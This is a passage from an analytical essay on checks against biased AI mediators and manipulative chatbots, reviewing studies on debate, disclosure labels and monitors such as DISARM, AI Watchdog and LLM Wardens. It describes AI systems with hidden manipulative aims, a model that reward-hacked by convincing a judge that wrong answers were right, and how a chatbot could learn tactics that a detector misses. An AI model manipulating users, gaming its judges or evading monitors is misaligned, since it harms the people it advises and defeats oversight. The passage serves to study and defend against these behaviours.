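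A service therefore has to choose who supplies the numbers. The parties can supply them and check the result with a calculator, but some worthwhile deals will fail. Having the mediator supply them might save those deals, but neither party could check its work. The service could reduce this problem by having the mediator record its estimates before it learns which party is a regular customer, and by having ordinary software calculate the price. Researchers could also test the mediator on volunteers with assigned limits, which would show whether it tends to underestimate sellers' limits. In an actual sale, however, the seller would have to trust that the mediator was behaving as it had in the tests.

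The formula also depends on the parties' limits at the time it is applied. If the seller's limit falls to £40 the night before she moves house, the formula gives £70 instead of £80, so a mediator could still favour the buyer by letting the talks drag on. Even without a delay, some people would think it unfair to pay someone less because she is desperate. A deadline for the mediator's proposal would help prevent delay but would not address the objection about fairness.

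### Approval and objection

Many proposed safeguards let people reject what the mediator produces. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes several. Forethought wants developers to build tools that help people reach agreements, and to design them with possible abuses in mind. In one sketch, an AI system briefly interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, circulates a summary of their positions and suggests next steps. People approve or complain, and the system tries again, with more rounds for more important decisions.

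Requiring each party's approval stops a mediator from imposing terms that people know to be worse than no agreement. Letting people complain helps when the mediator has misdescribed their views, because they know best what they meant. But neither procedure does much to control how the mediator divides the gains from a deal, since a seller can approve £65 without knowing that £95 was possible. The main drawbacks are the time these procedures take and the power that a veto gives to anyone stubborn enough to hold out.

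People may also not use a right to object. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. Users can edit, rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Only 8 of 91 users had revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many may never have looked. A right to object would therefore do little to limit a mediator that treated silence as consent, so a service should require each party to agree actively, at least to the final terms.

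### Guarantees for groups

A mediator that summarises a large group's views can manipulate the result by leaving people out. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) devised a procedure with a mathematical guarantee against this. It produces a short list of statements and assigns each person to one, with the same number of people per statement. With 100 people and five statements, each statement gets 20 people.

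The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, applies to any group of 20 or more people who would all say that some other statement captures their view at least "very well." The list must give at least one of them a statement they rate that highly. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones that nobody has thought of.

To achieve this, a model writes the statement that makes the twentieth most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. The 20 people who like it most are assigned to it and removed from the pool, and the model repeats the process with the other 80. In a trial on abortion policy, the researchers produced five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans and tested them on 100 others. In the second group, 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

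The proof assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it ordered pairs of different ratings correctly 87% of the time. It was also poor at choosing which people to group together, so Fish and colleagues used a standard clustering method for most of that task and the model for the writing. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), warns that GPT-4o's answers come with no guarantees, can depend heavily on the prompt and may be biased.

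Even with perfect predictions, the model could slant the wording of a statement as long as the ratings did not fall. Groups of fewer than 20 have no protection, and in a larger group a single member can be enough to satisfy the guarantee. The procedure also produces five different statements instead of a single answer, so someone still has to decide what to do about them. It does not help the buyer and seller. With two people and one agreement, the guarantee rules out a price only if another price would lift both of them above a level that both are currently below, so it rules out no price from £60 to £100.

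### Published instructions and the AI Reflector

Publishing a mediator's instructions makes it harder to hide a line that favours one side, like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues found in Grok's instructions. However, published instructions do not reveal tendencies that the model learned in training, and the parties have to trust that the company is running the version it published. A party who has read the instructions can also write messages designed to exploit them.

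*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for the AI Reflector, a system that talks to people before a discussion but takes no part in it. The instructions forbid it to argue for or against a policy, to praise or criticise anyone's view, or to try to make anyone less extreme. It can introduce an opposing consideration but must not raise a series of objections. If people ask for facts, it suggests they look them up.

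In the experiment, 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with the AI Reflector, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. A model then scored the quality of each discussion, including how well people justified their views and how much they respected counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that used the AI Reflector scored above the median group that watched the video. Writing alone produced no clear improvement. The benefit was mostly in groups whose members disagreed.

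The scores need some caution because the same model, Gemma 4, both ran the AI Reflector and judged the discussions. It might give higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. However, its scores agreed well with those of another model and with human judgments of 108 messages.

The AI Reflector did not change people's opinions more overall than writing or watching a video did. From start to finish, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the AI Reflector, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video, and the direction of change was similar. But the changes came earlier with the AI Reflector. During the reflection stage, 13.8% of the people who used it switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 7.4% of those who wrote and 6.4% of those who watched the video.

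Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the system does not steer people. That is reasonable for these three policies, but everyone in the study then had a discussion with other people, which may have evened out the effects of the first stage. A seller who agrees a price straight after a private chat would have no such discussion. Li and colleagues also warn that even a carefully designed neutral AI could subtly steer opinion, and they call for open instructions and further audits.

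The design also limits the AI Reflector's power, whatever its instructions. Because it never hears from the other side and leaves before the discussion starts, it cannot pass on facts selectively, choose a price or draft terms. It could still change what someone is willing to accept. A drawback of these limits is that the Reflector cannot find a deal for the parties. In the deposit dispute, it would never learn both that the tenant wanted quick payment and that the landlord wanted to avoid a bad review, so they would have to discover that trade themselves.

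### Swapping the parties

An auditor can look for favouritism by running the same invented dispute twice and swapping a detail that should make no difference. In a dispute over the price of a bicycle, the mediation company's regular customer might be the buyer in the first run and the seller in the second. If the price rises from £65 to £95, the mediator is favouring regular customers. The auditor could also swap which party speaks first, writes more fluently, or has a name that suggests a particular ethnic background.

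An auditor who swaps the parties to test a mediator for bias has to leave the merits of the case unchanged. If the auditor only exchanged the names of a landlord and a tenant in the file, a fair mediator might well change its proposal, because the landlord has to prove the damage and so is in a different legal position from the tenant.

No study of AI mediation covered here has run such an audit. Low and colleagues did something similar when they asked models which of two statements better represented a person. They presented each pair in both orders and counted only the verdicts that stayed the same, because a model's choice can depend on which statement comes first. An AI mediator's output could likewise depend on which party's account comes first.

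Such audits can detect unequal treatment whether it comes from instructions, training or accident, and the auditor does not need to understand how the mediator works. They cannot detect pressure that falls equally on both parties, such as hurrying everyone into signing, or favouritism linked to a detail that nobody thought to swap. A model that recognised the invented disputes could also behave better in them than in real ones. Auditors need to run each case many times, because a model may give different answers to the same case, and they need access to the same system that customers use.

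### An adviser for each side

A party who can talk only to the mediator depends on which facts the mediator presents. In another of Forethought's sketches, each person has an AI delegate that works only for them. The delegates talk to each other through a neutral mediator run by a trusted third party. Each delegate then brings its person a proposal and explains why it would be hard to get more.

A separate adviser is a good defence against framing and selective facts. If the mediator described £65 as half the original price, the seller's adviser could point out that similar bicycles sell for £90. But the adviser does not know the buyer's limit either, so it could not tell her that he would have paid £100. Advisers may also make some deals harder to reach by helping their clients mislead the mediator. Forethought accepts, citing the impossibility theorems, that misleading the mediator will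 sometimes benefit a party. It hopes to make such occasions rare, unprofitable or hard to recognise, but a more capable adviser would presumably recognise more of them.

Separate advisers may also be less independent than they look. On the platform Low and colleagues studied, opinions that agents wrote from a stored profile of their user resembled each other more than opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, and longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is tentative because only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic. Still, it suggests that an adviser should question its client about the specific dispute.

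According to Forethought, no one has yet solved the problem of making a delegate serve someone's real interests instead of flattering them. If one party can afford a much better adviser than the other, the arrangement may also widen the gap that a neutral mediator was supposed to close.

### Private conversations

The parties could forbid private conversations, so that each of them sees everything the mediator reads and writes. The mediator could not then tell them different things. But the seller would no longer admit that she would take £60, and the tenant might not mention needing the money by Friday. If Gottardi and Mezzetti are right, some settlements also cannot be reached without private meetings.

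Narrower limits would preserve more of the mediator's usefulness. The service could require the mediator to pass on everything a party has cleared for sharing. If the buyer had cleared both facts, the mediator could not tell the seller about the cheaper bicycle in the shop but leave out the buyer's new job. Parties might clear less, though, if they knew the mediator had to share all of it. The service could also stop the mediator from asking about deadlines until the parties had agreed a price, but the mediator would then miss settlements that depend on trading speed for money.

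### Confidentiality and sealed records

Forethought suggests that, where the stakes are high, a mediator might run on transparent code with cryptographic protection, but says the necessary security does not exist yet. Such protection would stop the mediator from leaking what one party tells it to the other, and could stop the company from reusing the information. The mediator could still use each party's price limit to steer the price, and this would be harder to discover because nobody else could see both limits.

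An independent auditor could see the parties' limits, meaning the worst terms each would accept, under certain conditions. In Forethought's sketch of confidential verification, two organisations hire an AI auditor to examine one's private data. The auditor answers agreed questions, reports whether it had the access it needed, and then deletes the data. A mediation service could adapt this by sealing a record of each case, including the parties' limits and the mediator's estimates. The auditor would open a random sample and publish only how the gains were divided, for example between regular customers and everyone else. The parties would have to state their limits honestly for the record. They might do so more readily after signing, when their answers can no longer change the price.

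Forethought's proposal for AI arbitration, in which a system decides disputes instead of mediating them, includes sampling audits like this and a right of appeal. Either party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger fee for a human review. Appeals suit mediation less well, because both parties agreed to the terms and the seller has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong. But a mediation service could promise to reopen any case in which the audit found favouritism.

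Sealed records have to be kept until someone audits them, and they could be stolen in the meantime. Forethought also warns that confidential tools for reaching agreements could help companies fix prices, criminals organise or a small group plan a coup. A mediator that protects the secrets of a buyer and a seller could also protect those of two companies fixing prices, and an audit that checked only how they divided the gains would not detect the price-fixing.

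## Opposing advocates, monitors and other outside checks

An audit of sealed records finds favouritism only after people have signed, but other checks work during the conversation. A second model can argue the other side or watch for manipulation, and a notice can disclose the first model's instructions. None of these makes the persuader less capable. If they work, they weaken premise 2, because people no longer have to spot manipulation unaided. They also weaken premise 4, because a safeguard outside the model can stay in place when those inside it are removed.

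### Two advocates and a judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. In the deposit dispute, one model might argue that the tenant would win in court and the other that the landlord would. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, in the hope that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

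Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the full story and argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, a lone adviser with the same total number of words argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a lone adviser and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

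The researchers then made the advocates more persuasive without retraining them, mainly by having them write several arguments and using another model to pick the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers, who had no opponent to answer them, did. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argued well for right answers, so lone advisers had more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones. This part of the study used only models as judges, so it does not show that people would benefit in the same way.

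### Whether debate beats a good adviser

Later experiments with people have mostly favoured debate, but by smaller margins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a lone adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a lone adviser again made little difference.

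The second result is weaker than it looks. The judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answer could have produced about half of the gain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

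The comparison with a lone adviser also favours debate, because the adviser in these experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time after an adviser argued for the right answer and 37% after one argued for the wrong answer, compared with 70% after a debate. A lone adviser would therefore have done better than debate if it had argued for the right answer more than about 70% of the time.

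*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises a similar objection. In its two studies, giving human judges extra help produced no overall gain over just consulting a strong model that could choose which answer to defend. It adds that no known published test had shown such a gain for human judges using a modern frontier model.

Debate has sometimes passed this harder test with models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model defend its own solution to a programming or logic problem, then added a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic helped the judge in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. There, the judge also checked the solution less often when it had a critic's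 opinion to summarise.

Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate also varied among model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Debate as a training method

Debate can also supply the reward during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was only about two percentage points higher with the critic, but it lasted, which matters when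 nobody has the right answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

But without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining some points properly. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the players face restrictions. Adding an opponent is therefore not enough if the judge favours whoever says more, as people seemed to when they talked to chatbots about politics.

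### When competition favours the truth

These experiments suggest that three things make debate work. The advocates need comparable skill and access to the facts, or the stronger one may win with the weaker case. The judge needs evidence it can check. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. The judge also has to check that evidence instead of deferring to whoever spoke last or most confidently.

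A long exchange seems less important. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed the rebuttals, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

Someone talking to a persuasive chatbot usually has none of these advantages. They have to be both opponent and judge, and they often know less than the chatbot and cannot check its claims as fast as it makes them. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, and suggest that this benefit may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. People's confidence is not a reliable substitute for an opponent, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence in that study were wrong.

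An opposing advocate could point out what the other side omitted, which a fact-checker cannot do. If the mediator told the tenant only about the delays of going to court, an advocate for the tenant would have a strong reason to mention the landlord's burden of proof. The advocate could not mention the lost receipts unless it knew about them. A debate also could not settle the price of the bicycle, because there is no correct price.

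### Labels and warnings

A notice is much easier to provide than a second advocate. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated.

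Participants learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of them in every group knew they were talking to an AI. An earlier experiment on written policy messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), also found no significant effect, even though almost everyone believed the labels.

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its goal. The effect fell to 6.3 points, roughly half its size when the aim was hidden. The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups and no information about what people had seen, so this comes close to the test of concealment that the UBI experiment could not provide. But the notice revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so any of the three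 could have mattered most.

Such a notice depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that does not need the company's cooperation. They told participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings of this kind reduced persuasion by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

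The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, but it may still have made accurate advice less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand did not test it on accurate corrections, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a different warning, about political bias, weakened the effect of such corrections by 28%. In the conspiracy experiments, the ratio of debunking to misleading persuasion was about 1.1, and the truth constraint raised it to about 2.4. A warning that weakened both equally would leave the ratio unchanged. One that cut misleading persuasion by 48% and debunking by 28% would raise it to about 1.5, but those figures come from different warnings and topics.

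### Exposing tactics as they happen

Interfaces can also point out manipulative tactics during the conversation. Smith and colleagues built one called DISARM and tested it on 488 Americans who asked an AI for advice. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the AI's third reply, people using DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply classified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic and an explanation of the aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

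Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the hidden aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Everyone who had the tags also saw the notice, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reduction came from the tags. The notice could explain some of it, since a general warning alone halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. The DISARM experiment also had no honest adviser, so it could not measure whether DISARM would make people reject good advice.

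DISARM made people rate the advice as more biased and the AI as less ethical, but it had less effect on whether they planned to follow the advice. About 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. Participants disputed the AI's claims about six times as often as its motives.

Noticing manipulation and resisting it were even less closely connected in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that slipped in tactics such as flattery, or praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than its neighbour. For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and displayed a dismissible warning when a detector found one of these tactics. Participants with the dog followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of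 the time, compared with 71.7% for those without it, but they were not significantly better at noticing the tactics. Of all participants, 80% never flagged a manipulative message.

Flattery was the most effective tactic, and people rarely flagged it. They noticed false claims of human experience more often, but usually went along with those too. More demanding defences did no better than the dismissible warning. Neither explaining the tactics beforehand nor making people write a reply to each warning had a significant effect on their choices. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It still suggests that a designer who measured only whether people could spot manipulation might discard a warning that worked.

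### A second model that gives advice

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) used a model to watch a user's conversation with an AI and privately advise the user, who was free to ignore the advice. They tested this "warden" on 120 people who chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment, and decided which files a coding assistant could open. An AI with a hidden aim achieved that aim 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it.

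The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow honest advice. It too often treated an honest adviser's discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering, and it sometimes cast suspicion on an honest broker for recommending the fund with the best expected return.

Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how many advisers are manipulative. It prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with manipulative advisers and causes 8.6 per 100 with honest ones. If rejecting good advice does as much harm as accepting bad advice, the warden is a net benefit only when more than about a fifth of conversations are with manipulative advisers (8.6 / 43.6). The threshold would be lower if being manipulated were worse than missing good advice, as it usually is with fraud. Some of the false alarms were also fairly harmless, since people who hesitated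 to give the honest coding assistant access to a folder typically offered it specific files instead.

An independent fact-checking assistant has a narrower job because it only has to assess claims. A second chatbot can undo the damage from a conversation promoting a conspiracy theory, but only if it is available when people need it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with this kind of assistant reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to judge claims on their own.

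### What a detector can see

Each of these systems has different information about the persuader:

| Check | What it sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watchdog's detector | One message and the reply to it | Pressure that builds up over several replies |
| Warden | The whole conversation | Relevant facts that nobody mentions |
| DISARM | The manipulative AI's own plan for each reply | Anything the plan leaves out |
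| Opposing advocate | The conversation and its own evidence | Facts that only the persuader knows |

DISARM uses the best information, but that information is also the hardest to get. Smith and colleagues had the AI choose and record a tactic before writing each reply, and a real manipulator would have no reason to share that record. They also tried a classifier that read only the text, but it agreed with two human raters little better than chance (0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The human raters agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. Agreement was similar, at 0.43, among the five students who labelled group conversations for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025). The students found shaming fairly easy to recognise, but struggled with accusations, denials and people pretending to be innocent.

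Agreement was much higher in the *AI Watchdog* study, where two of the researchers had an agreement score of 0.78 when judging whether a message contained one of five tactics. But the researchers had scripted those tactics to be recognisable. A detector that does well on obvious flattery could still fail on the guilt trips and half-truths that human judges disagree about. It is also hard to say what the correct answer is in these cases without an agreed standard.

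Legitimate emotional appeals are especially hard for a detector to judge. To assess the frightening statistics given to the smoker, it would need to know how large the risk really is and, on Klenk's account, why the chatbot chose those figures. AI Watchdog's definition of "sneaking" creates a similar problem for mediation, because it covers any topic the user never raised that the AI presents as a natural next step. A mediator could meet that definition just by doing its job well, for example by suggesting that one party pay quickly in exchange for the other's promise not to post a bad review.

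None of these experiments measured how often a detector flags fair emotional appeals or tested one on an adviser that misled people only by leaving things out. A detector can detect an imbalance in the text, such as four warm sentences about one hotel and one plain sentence about another, but it can't identify an omitted fact from the conversation alone, such as that the landlord has lost the receipts. A mediation service could give the detector the full case file, but the detector would then also have access to everyone's secrets.

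### Whether the monitor has to keep up

A monitor does not seem to need to be as capable as the persuader. Wachowiak and colleagues varied the warden's strength in simulated conversations where both adviser and user were models. The adviser achieved its hidden aim 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. The weak warden therefore achieved almost 90% of the reduction that the equally capable one did. This is plausible because recognising a sales trick is often easier than inventing one, and because any warning may make the listener more cautious. But simulated users are poor stand-ins for people, and the warden also cut the success of honest advisers in these simulations by 14.8 percentage points.

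Nobody had trained those advisers to get past a warden. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows what might happen if someone did, since their model learned to exploit a fixed judge that had no critic to help it. It learned faster with a weaker judge, although an extra round of debate made up for the difference. A company that rewarded its chatbot both for sales and for avoiding a detector's warnings might similarly teach it to use whatever tactics the detector missed. The company would then see fewer warnings without any fall in manipulation. Keeping the detector out of training and having someone else run it would reduce this risk.

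In Khan and colleagues' debates, improving both advocates helped the judge find the truth, because the advocate with the right answer had better evidence to use. If persuaders and monitors improve together, the monitor might similarly gain more than the persuader on questions where it can look up the facts. It would gain much less where the persuader's advantage is private information, such as the buyer's true limit in the bicycle sale, because even a skilled monitor can't learn that limit from a conversation that doesn't reveal it.

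A more capable monitor is also a more capable persuader, because it works by changing what people decide. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and it sometimes talked them out of good choices by mistake. A company that controlled both the adviser and the warden could do this on purpose, by having the warden cast doubt on any advice that favoured a competitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore kept their detector separate from the chatbot and built it on an open-weight model, so that people might eventually run one on their own devices. Their prototype still sent each conversation to the researchers' server.
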